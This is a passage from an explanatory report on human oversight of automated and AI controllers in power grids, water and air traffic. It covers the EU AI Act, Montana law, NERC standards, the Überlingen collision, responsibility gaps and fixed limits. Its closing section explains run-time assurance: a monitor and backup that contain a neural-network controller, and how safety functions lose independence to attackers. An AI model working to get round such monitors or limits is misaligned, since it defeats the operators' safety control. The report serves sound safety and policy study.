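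Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A company that assigned one person to oversee fifty substations would not clearly break the rule. A regulator would have to argue that nobody can oversee that many in a storm without more support, and would need figures to prove it.

Deployers must also suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. A utility can safely suspend a system only if it can run the network without it, but neither article requires a tested manual fallback.

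### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI used as "safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity (Springlex, 2024).

Railways and air traffic control are not on that list. Trains and cars come under separate EU product laws, and Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of those laws. The Act requires the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules for those products. If a power cut like San Francisco's happened in the EU, AI that ran the traffic lights could come under Article 14, while the stranded driverless taxis would come mainly under vehicle law.

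The EU revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

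ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage in the original Act, describes safety components more narrowly than the definition does, as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Taken literally, this covers an AI fire alarm in a data centre but not an AI system that the grid can't run without, so the law would require less of a utility the more it depended on its AI. The definition should prevail, because recitals help to interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

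The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples, among others:

| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but doesn't directly trigger changes |
| Water and gas | An AI pressure sensor in a water network | AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
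| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | AI that forecasts demand, or warns the control centre of a likely outage |

The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies an anomaly detector that supports decisions about shutdown as high-risk, but not a detector whose findings a human operator checks, because the second only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". But enriching a decision-making process is much the same as supporting a decision.

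The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission points out that a false warning doesn't cause an outage and that the operator has other safeguards, but it doesn't discuss a failure to warn, which was the problem in 2003. Under its reasoning, an AI version of FirstEnergy's alarm system could plausibly be classified either way.

In one example, a system that forecasts grid imbalances under a worker's supervision is not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. The Commission considers the link to harm indirect. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reasonably describes this high-risk category as a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. Most advisory tools that utilities now use would probably stay outside it.

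These examples are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Two protections that infrastructure customers don't get

Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. The Act exempts the infrastructure systems in Annex III from this requirement, as the European Commission's *Article 27* page confirms.

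The same systems are exempt from the right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can generally ask a deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them and is based on a high-risk system's output. If a learned system chose which homes to disconnect during a cold spell, the residents would have no such right under the Act. The utility might still have to tell them it had used AI, because Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them, with no exemption for infrastructure.

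The exemption makes some sense for equipment that reacts only to frequency, since every customer would get the same explanation. It is harder to defend for a system that chooses between customers. In Texas, the most important question about the load shedding was why certain circuits were on the list, and an assessment beforehand might have prompted someone to ask it.

### When the European rules take effect

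Articles 14 and 26 don't yet bind any utility. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. A privately owned utility that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting either article. It would lose the exemption if retraining the model counted as a significant design change, but the Omnibus doesn't specify whether it does.

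Companies that provide or use AI, whether or not it is high-risk, must already support the development of AI literacy among the staff who work with it. Under the Omnibus, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Guidelines and standards should provide more practical detail. In early September 2026, the Commission still labelled its classification guidelines a draft on its website. The Commission must also write guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has already produced a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to Article 14.

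The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Engineers are therefore likely to consult the standard more often than the article.

### Article 14 and a machine that acts in milliseconds

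Suppose a utility installs a learned relay that decides within 100 milliseconds which customers to disconnect. Article 14 could require a person to approve each disconnection, require only that a person be able to stop the relay, or be satisfied by sound design alone.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act almost certainly doesn't require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Its fifth paragraph does set an approval rule for AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it. No such rule exists for infrastructure. The power to "override or reverse" an output also implies that some outputs take effect before anyone has approved them. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise conclude that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

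The article's purpose supports this reading. Oversight is meant to reduce risk, but making a protective device wait for a person can increase it, as Spain's manually switched reactors showed.

Article 14 requires that people can stop the relay, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Nobody can interrupt a disconnection that takes 100 milliseconds, but an operator can take the relay out of service and reconnect the customers. How much this helps depends on how the relay fails. If it wrongly disconnected one circuit every 30 seconds and the operator took three minutes to find and disable it, about six circuits would lose power. If it disconnected a whole city at once, the operator could disable it only after the city had lost power.

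Safety therefore has to come mainly from sound design. The provider could, for example, cap how much demand the relay may disconnect at once and prevent the relay from changing the cap. Article 14 allows for such measures, and the Act's separate requirements on risk management and robustness also apply.

The article tells providers to match oversight to a system's autonomy and context, so it is difficult to read it as letting utilities use fixed-rule relays at this speed but not learned ones. A strict regulator might still draw that line, arguing that nobody "effectively" oversees a machine if they can act only after the harm is done. The policy would be defensible, because engineers can read a fixed rule in advance. No court has decided the question, since the article doesn't yet apply.

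### Montana's shutdown duty, before and after

The US state of Montana came close to adopting a simpler rule in 2025, when it passed the Right to Compute Act, which mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers and software. The original version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), also had a section on critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part. That section required deployers to make sure that they could take the AI out of control and put people back in charge "within a reasonable amount of time".

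The bill required deployers to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause. They also had to test and annually review a policy that included a fallback for keeping the facility running without the AI.

Legislators removed all of this before passing the bill. Under the law now in force, set out in the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system that is reasonable". In developing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

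The final version, the Montana Legislature's enrolled *Right to Compute Act* (2025), is weaker. The section lets a company put the AI in charge before writing the policy, and it doesn't require any testing. It also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision", which the law doesn't define, or is a substantial factor in one. It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment for someone else, much like exceptions in the EU's Act.

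The original bill would have made Montana's utilities preserve the ability to return AI-controlled facilities to human control. This duty, which was later deleted, would have helped if people stopped trusting a machine. The Washington Metro could return to manual driving in 2009 because it still had operators who could drive. The duty would not have helped with a failure as fast as the Iberian blackout, because no reasonable time for handing control to people would have been short enough.

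Shutdown duties did not spread with the idea of a right to compute, at least at first. MultiState's April 2025 review of state legislation, *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, identified only one other explicit proposal for such a right, a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire. Arizona had just passed a related law, but it only stops local governments from restricting computing in people's homes.

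### South Korea and North America

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the European rules apply. It covers "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as energy, drinking water and transport. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and ensure that people manage and supervise it.

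Unlike Article 14, the Korean Act doesn't list what those supervisors must be able to do. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For now, the law encourages companies to name a supervisor but gives them little reason to check whether that person could stop a failure.

In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from several countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, provide failsafes and include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also advises against letting large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make safety decisions. It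 suits a control room better than most general AI laws do, but it is voluntary.

The binding rules for North American grids don't mention AI, yet some come closer to requiring real control. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to keep their part of the grid reliable by acting themselves or instructing others. A power plant or utility that receives an instruction must follow it unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The duty applies whatever software the operator uses for advice.

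Other NERC standards respond to specific ways people lost control. TOP-010 requires equipment that alerts operators when their alarm software fails, as it did at FirstEnergy. After the Texas blackouts, NERC revised its emergency standard, EOP-011, to require plans for manual load shedding to account for the gas facilities that power stations rely on.

NERC's standard for automatic load shedding, PRC-006, also offers a good model for overseeing fast machines. It requires planners to simulate, at least once every five years, whether the relays would stop a fall in frequency, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a disconnection. People therefore have to test the machine's behaviour before they need it. Five years may be too long for a learned system, particularly one that engineers retrain every month, and simulation can't reveal a danger that nobody includes in it.

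### Does an oversight rule make bad systems look safe?

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, while others require officials to keep their discretion or play a meaningful part in decisions.

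Green cites evidence that people are poor at judging an algorithm's advice and correcting its mistakes, and argues that a policy relying on them to do so gives little protection. Such a policy still reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

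He was writing about algorithms that judge people, for instance in courts and welfare offices, where it is often unclear what the right answer would have been. Grid engineers can test a relay in advance and can usually tell afterwards whether it should have tripped, so a bad device is less likely to stay in use for years because a person is supervising it. But his starting point applies to control rooms too, given the evidence of automation bias among pilots.

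The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. Article 14 adds oversight to the requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, so a provider can't excuse a defective system by pointing to the person watching it. The criticism applies better to the Commission's draft examples. There, an anomaly detector falls outside the high-risk category partly because an operator checks its findings, so the rule that the operator must be able to oversee it effectively doesn't apply. The draft relies on the operator's check working, which Green says policies should not assume.

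The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, made a similar criticism in 2025, warning that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its errors. It also proposed definitions of the two adjectives usually applied to oversight, without claiming to interpret the law. Under these definitions, oversight is "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and isn't just a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

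These definitions are useful because they require a utility to compare what happens with and without the supervisor, not just draw up an organisation chart. But if a machine made no mistakes for a year, its supervisor would have improved nothing, even if they were ready to step in at any moment. A better test is whether the supervisor would have improved the decisions if the machine had been wrong, which a utility can check with drills and planted errors. The EDPS also discusses only real-time oversight, so its definitions are of little use for a relay that acts in milliseconds.

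A supervisor's employer can also undermine oversight in ways that a better interface would not fix. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre found that participants were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

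*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft of Article 14 of the AI Act for saying little about what overseers in public services were responsible for. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring that overseers have authority and support, but a company can grant authority on paper and still discourage overseers from using it.

Green would instead place the main duty on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using it is appropriate and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. This seems at least as reasonable for a monopoly utility as for a welfare office. Many places already have energy regulators that hold public hearings and could review the case.

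One objection is that institutions can comply on paper as easily as individuals can. A utility could meet the institutional duty in Montana's final law with a document that nobody reads. The NERC rules on alarms and automatic load shedding are better because they require a working device or a simulation that an auditor can check. The deleted Montana section would also have been better because it required companies to test their fallback.

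Individual oversight still matters where there is time for it. Someone has to notice that a forecast looks wrong or refuse to restore a line that a repair crew is working on, and an institution can only do this through its staff. But the institution decides how much time those people have, how they train and whether to punish them for a mistaken override. The Commission could use its guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 to ask for evidence of these conditions, such as the results of a drill in which a utility runs the network with its AI controller switched off.

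## Who has authority and who is responsible when person and machine disagree

Laws on human oversight require someone to supervise a machine, but they rarely settle what should happen when the supervisor and the machine give opposite instructions. Such a conflict raises three questions: whose instruction prevails at that moment, who has to answer for the result and may deserve blame, and who pays the victims. People often confuse these questions, although the answers can be three different parties. The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 is a good test case because investigators or courts considered all three.

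### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard collided with a Boeing 757 carrying freight and two pilots, killing everyone on both aircraft. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when a collision is about 35 seconds away, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

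The Swiss company Skyguide managed this part of German airspace from Zurich. According to the official German investigation (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), a single controller was handling all of the Zurich centre's traffic. His colleague had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller then had to guide a delayed Airbus to the small airport at Friedrichshafen, which meant moving to a second workstation with a different radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale.

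Technicians were modifying the centre's systems that night. Their work disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and nothing on his screen showed that it was off. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines. The backup telephone was faulty, so he wasted time trying to call Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert had worked, tried to phone him eleven times but couldn't get through. Three other colleagues were in the room to support the technical work, but nobody had told him what their jobs were.

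The BFU calculates that the controller had to order the Tupolev to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but he gave the order a minute too late.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
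| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's captain obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the system's "climb" instruction. The pilot in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down", and the crew kept descending.

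According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account of the accident by the US regulator, the FAA, each crew was following its own training. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots to put TCAS first. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. The rules of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, were no clearer. A largely technical annex required pilots to avoid such manoeuvres, while the operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement".

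Either priority rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Both aircraft started at about 36,000 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the gap would have been wider.

### A rule that puts the machine first

In October 2002 BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. Code7700's page for pilots, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that ICAO has since adopted this priority.

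There are good reasons to prefer the machine here. TCAS issues instructions to climb or descend only when the controller's efforts to keep the aircraft apart have failed or are failing. It recalculates the danger every second, whereas the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. TCAS also coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, and a controller who doesn't know what those instructions are can easily undo that coordination.

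The rule reduces individuals' control at that moment. Pilots have to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves no time to discuss it, and a controller who hears that they are following TCAS must not try to change their flight path. But the rule is also a form of human control, because people chose it after studying how discretion had failed. They limited it to one danger and a period of seconds, allowed pilots to disobey if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and returned authority to the controller afterwards. Pilots now are better able to avoid a collision than a pilot who had to choose between conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller in 2002, although they have less discretion.

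The strongest reason to doubt the rule is that it also binds pilots when the machine's advice is bad. The Boeing crew obeyed a TCAS instruction to descend faster, which narrowed the gap because the Tupolev was descending too. TCAS could reverse its instructions only under certain conditions, which this encounter didn't meet. Engineers later changed the reversal logic. People who give a machine priority therefore have to keep looking for cases where obeying it does harm.

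Responsibility should move with authority, and ICAO's rules already provided for this in 2002. Once an aircraft left its assigned path to follow TCAS, the controller was no longer responsible for keeping it clear of other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. This arrangement was weak because the controller learned of the change only by radio. The Boeing crew reported it 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, while the controller was talking to the Airbus crew. The BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

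### Who answered and who paid

By law, the BFU's investigation could not assign blame. It listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as immediate causes, and the tolerated understaffing and contradictory rules as systemic causes. The report criticised Skyguide most widely, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

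The controller never faced a court. In February 2004, three months before the BFU published its report, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

Other courts have held lower-level staff responsible. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a trainee controller confused their flight numbers, and one crew followed his instruction instead of the one from the plane's collision-avoidance system, TCAS. About a hundred people were injured. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the trainee and his supervisor in 2010.

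The Swiss court found the managers of a company guilty, but compensation followed different rules. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline. No German official had told either aircraft what to do, but the country had no valid legal basis for leaving control of its airspace to a Swiss company. Germany appealed, and the dispute later ended in a settlement.

### The responsibility gap

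Engineers could work out what TCAS would do in any encounter, so it was possible to ask who had failed to plan for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn may leave nobody to ask. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
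2. Some learning machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, and others doubt that they are a problem in themselves.

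Few people would dispute that today's machines can't be held responsible. Engineers often can't predict a learned system's individual outputs, but a person can be responsible for harm without being able to predict the exact behaviour that causes it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict whom it will bite, but is responsible for the bite because the danger was obvious. Likewise, a utility's managers may be unable to predict which line a learned controller will disconnect, yet they can know that they haven't tested it in a storm. They are then responsible for the harm it causes in one because they decided to use it.

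This reply doesn't close every gap. Suppose the designers and managers tested the controller thoroughly, limited what it could do, and still missed a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Nobody would then be to blame, but this can happen with a bridge or a medicine too. More often, dozens of people each make a small mistake, and no mistake is bad enough to justify blaming one person for the whole disaster. The Swiss court dealt with this by judging each employee's part separately.

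Victims can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this requires only a fairly simple form of causal control, while criminal responsibility usually has stricter conditions. Veluwenkamp describes a related proposal to treat the users of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. A levy on electricity bills could similarly compensate people whom an automatic system wrongly disconnects. But if customers paid all of it, the utility would have less reason to prevent the mistakes. Compensation alone also doesn't give a family an explanation or establish whether someone did wrong.

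The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone, and the person who chooses may carry guilt for it afterwards. Giving the choice to a machine can spare them that guilt. A dispatcher who has to cut off either a care home or a district of freezing houses faces such a choice. Danaher's argument supports sparing the dispatcher, but it doesn't excuse whoever decided how the machine should rank the care home and the houses. That decision is political, and the officials who make it have time to explain it to the public.

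### The moral crumple zone

In earlier work, Danaher warned that people may pick a scapegoat when they want to punish someone for a machine's actions and nobody deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in an automated system this is likely to be the nearest human operator, who can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator in this position absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

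Her evidence is a set of well-known accidents and how people explained them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the equipment had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still put operator error first. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a confused crew to fly by hand. The crew stalled the plane, and 228 people died. Press coverage focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had shaped their skills and how suddenly it handed them control.

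Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they do not show how common it is. Official investigations of both accidents also criticised design and training. Some experimental evidence does support the pattern. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the car less than the driver.

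A case with a learned system is harder to judge. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified her. The safety driver was looking at her phone. US investigators criticised the driver's inattention, Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and the company's decision to put one person in each car instead of two. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Only the driver was charged, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had a chance to prevent the death, so she is not a pure example of a crumple zone, but Uber had given her a job in which inattention was predictable.

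### Does the threat of blame keep supervisors attentive?

One defence of blaming operators is that people watch more carefully if they know they will have to answer for what happens. If nobody on shift is responsible, each person may assume that someone else is checking.

Experiments support this up to a point. In a separate study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other things. The experiment with professional pilots found no significant benefit from imposing accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 research review suggests why results differ. Accountability tends to improve people's thinking when they know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached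 a judgement to someone whose opinion they can't guess. Punishing an operator after an accident because the outcome was bad meets few of these conditions.

Blame can also make people hide mistakes. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection if they promptly reported their errors, while keeping penalties for gross negligence. Reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds. Managers can use such reports to find and fix problems they would otherwise miss, though the increase doesn't prove that flying became safer.

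The evidence favours giving a named person a specific duty, such as checking a list of circuits before winter, and asking that person to explain how they did it. It gives much less support to making whoever is on shift answer for everything the machine does.

### Before anyone blames an operator

An operator deserves blame only if they had a real opportunity to know what was wrong and to act on it. Effective oversight requires the same opportunity. When a person and a machine can give conflicting instructions, the operator also needs a clear rule about which to follow.

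The Zurich controller's case shows that responsibility can change within a minute. Both aircraft were on his frequency and at the same height for more than three and a half minutes before his last chance to separate them properly. BFU says that he could in general have handled the traffic safely, but also that he was not in a position to perform all his tasks safely. Both can be true because three aircraft were manageable until the telephone failed and the Airbus took his attention. Some criticism of his late instruction is therefore fair, though his managers deserve more. Blaming him for contradicting TCAS would be unfair, because he didn't know which advisories the crews had received.

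The Tupolev's commander knew about the TCAS instruction to climb and was able to follow it. But he had about half a minute to act, the controller sounded certain, and his manual gave conflicting guidance, which the people who wrote the rules had had years to notice.

Companies should have to show that an operator had this opportunity before blaming the operator for an accident. The companies hold the staffing rosters, maintenance plans, alarm records and training results, which an operator usually can't get alone. If the records show that the alert was off and the second person had gone to bed, the inquiry should start with whoever allowed that.

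## Ways to keep control without approving each action

A person with half a minute to act, like the Tupolev's commander at Überlingen, depends mostly on decisions that other people made long before. Those people can control a machine without approving each action by limiting what it may do, putting a simpler safety device around it, extending its authority in stages, and keeping the service able to run without it. These methods fail in different ways, so utilities usually need several at once.

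### Limits fixed in advance

The simplest method is a rule about what the machine may do, where and when. Calvert describes "boxed autonomy", a version that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons, in which a person confines the system to an operational box. They would write the limits as if-then rules. The "if" part covers the system's mission, location and way of working, and the "then" part sets the control people must keep in that case.

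Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, applies limits of this kind to its power lines. In 2021 a tree touching one of its lines started the Dixie fire, which burned nearly a million acres. That year PG&E began making its protective equipment more sensitive in fire weather. If a branch hits a line with these "fast trip" settings, the equipment cuts the power within a tenth of a second, according to *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, a page by the state's utilities commission (CPUC). PG&E started with 11,500 miles of line. The settings now cover 46,000 miles and about two million customers, according to *ISM Status Update Report 8* by the Independent Safety Monitor, a consultancy that monitors the company under an arrangement the commission approved. The settings are fixed rules and involve no machine learning.

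People choose how sensitive the equipment is, which lines it protects and what weather counts as dangerous. Each day, PG&E decides whether to switch the settings on for 24 hours. After a trip, a crew normally inspects the line before anyone restores power. The urgent step of disconnecting the line is therefore automatic, but people control the slower step of reconnecting it, which could start a fire if the fault is still there. However, PG&E found three cases in 2025 in which an inspection had not worked as expected and staff re-energised a line that still had a fault.

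The outages are frequent. The table shows figures for the first seven months of each year, from Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025), an earlier report by the same monitor.

| January to July | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages on lines with the settings on | 964 | 731 | 1,108 | 1,186 |
| Customers who lost power | 852,179 | 689,082 | 925,215 | 925,505 |
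| Average time without power, in minutes | 181 | 204 | 156 | 141 |
| Reportable fires started by those lines | 17 | 7 | 22 | 10 |

The number of fires avoided is an estimate. PG&E says that its fast-trip programmes cut ignitions by 69 percent compared with 2018–2020, after adjusting for weather and counting only days of elevated fire risk. If that figure applied to the first seven months of 2025, the programmes prevented about 22 fires, because the lines started 10 and would otherwise have started about 32. There were roughly 53 outages and 42,000 customer interruptions for each fire prevented.

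This is a rough calculation. Some of the outages would have happened with ordinary settings too, and a comparison with earlier years may also reflect tree trimming and new equipment. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report* counts 57 reportable ignitions in the most fire-prone districts that year, the fewest on record, but this reflects all the company's measures together. PG&E has a more direct count for a related device that detects fallen wires. The device cut the power 217 times in 2025, and PG&E judged after inspections that 45 of those trips had probably prevented a fire.

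Whether preventing one ignition justifies 42,000 interruptions depends on how often an ignition becomes a disaster, and on who loses power. For the most part, PG&E decides this. CPUC's *SED Monthly Performance Report* acknowledges that the commission's formal guidance "has been limited". In July 2022, a group of community energy suppliers and rural counties asked the commission to adopt rules for fast-trip settings. PG&E and the state's two other large private utilities opposed the request, and the commission's president responded by ordering a public workshop.

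A second agency, Energy Safety, reviews the plans in which utilities must explain when they use the settings and what effect the settings have. It approved PG&E's plan in November 2024 but also asked for a better evaluation of the settings' safety impacts (Energy Safety, 2024). Outages can be dangerous too, for instance to someone who uses a breathing machine at home.

A limit can fail because the people who set it lack a relevant fact. Many rural homes pump their water from a well, so they lose water when the power goes out. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) says the company's customer databases identify these homes only when the customer has applied for a generator rebate on the basis of relying on a well. The utilities in Texas similarly didn't know which circuits fed gas facilities.

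Equipment can also operate outside the limits set for it. In December 2024 a supplier told PG&E that a faulty circuit board could make some line switches open and close without a command. PG&E had recorded six such events since January 2022 without finding the cause, and about 2,600 switch controllers of this type were in service. A switch that closes by itself can re-energise a damaged line before the crew arrives. None of the six events started a fire. PG&E had replaced most of the boards by September 2025, but one switch operated without a command two weeks after getting a new board. Filsinger Energy Partners also report that 23 percent of PG&E's nearly 30,000 relays are past their useful life.

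### An independent safety function

A second device can enforce a limit when the main controller fails to. A boiler's pressure relief valve does this mechanically, opening at a set pressure whatever the electronics are doing. To be independent, a safety function needs its own sensors, its own means of acting, and settings that the main controller cannot change.

Run-time assurance extends this idea to controllers too complex for engineers to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It works as follows:

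1. Engineers list the states the equipment must never reach, such as an overflowing tank.
2. They write a simple backup controller and prove that, if it takes over within a certain region of states, it can always keep the equipment out of the forbidden ones. This is the safe region.
3. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
4. A monitor calculates the worst state the action could lead to before the next check, allowing for errors in the sensors and the model.
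5. If that state is inside the safe region, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise it switches to the backup.
6. The main controller regains control only when the equipment is well inside the region again, so that the two don't keep alternating.

A monitor checks each action proposed by the main controller, a neural network, and allows it only if every state that could follow is within a defined safe region. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over and keeps the equipment within that region. Equipment that starts in the safe region therefore stays there, whatever the neural network proposes. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the model used to predict the equipment's behavior, but not the neural network.

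Suppose a water tank overflows at 500 centimetres. Its pump raises the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute and takes three minutes to stop. The monitor checks the level every minute with a gauge accurate to within 3 centimetres. By the next check, the true level could be 5 centimetres above the present reading, and stopping the pump could add another 6. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup once the gauge reads more than 489 centimetres. Below that, a learned controller can run the pump in any way without risk of overflow.

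Backups are harder to design for essential services. In this example, a backup that only stops the pump prevents an overflow but eventually leaves the town without water. The backup must also restart the pump when the level is low, and the monitor needs a second limit that leaves the backup enough time to do so.

The guarantee holds only if the engineers chose the right dangers and modelled the equipment correctly. Iberia's automatic defences against low frequency worked as designed in 2025 but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The safety function can also lose its independence. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its network. They could reprogram the controllers because someone had left a physical key in the programming position. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which exposed the attack.

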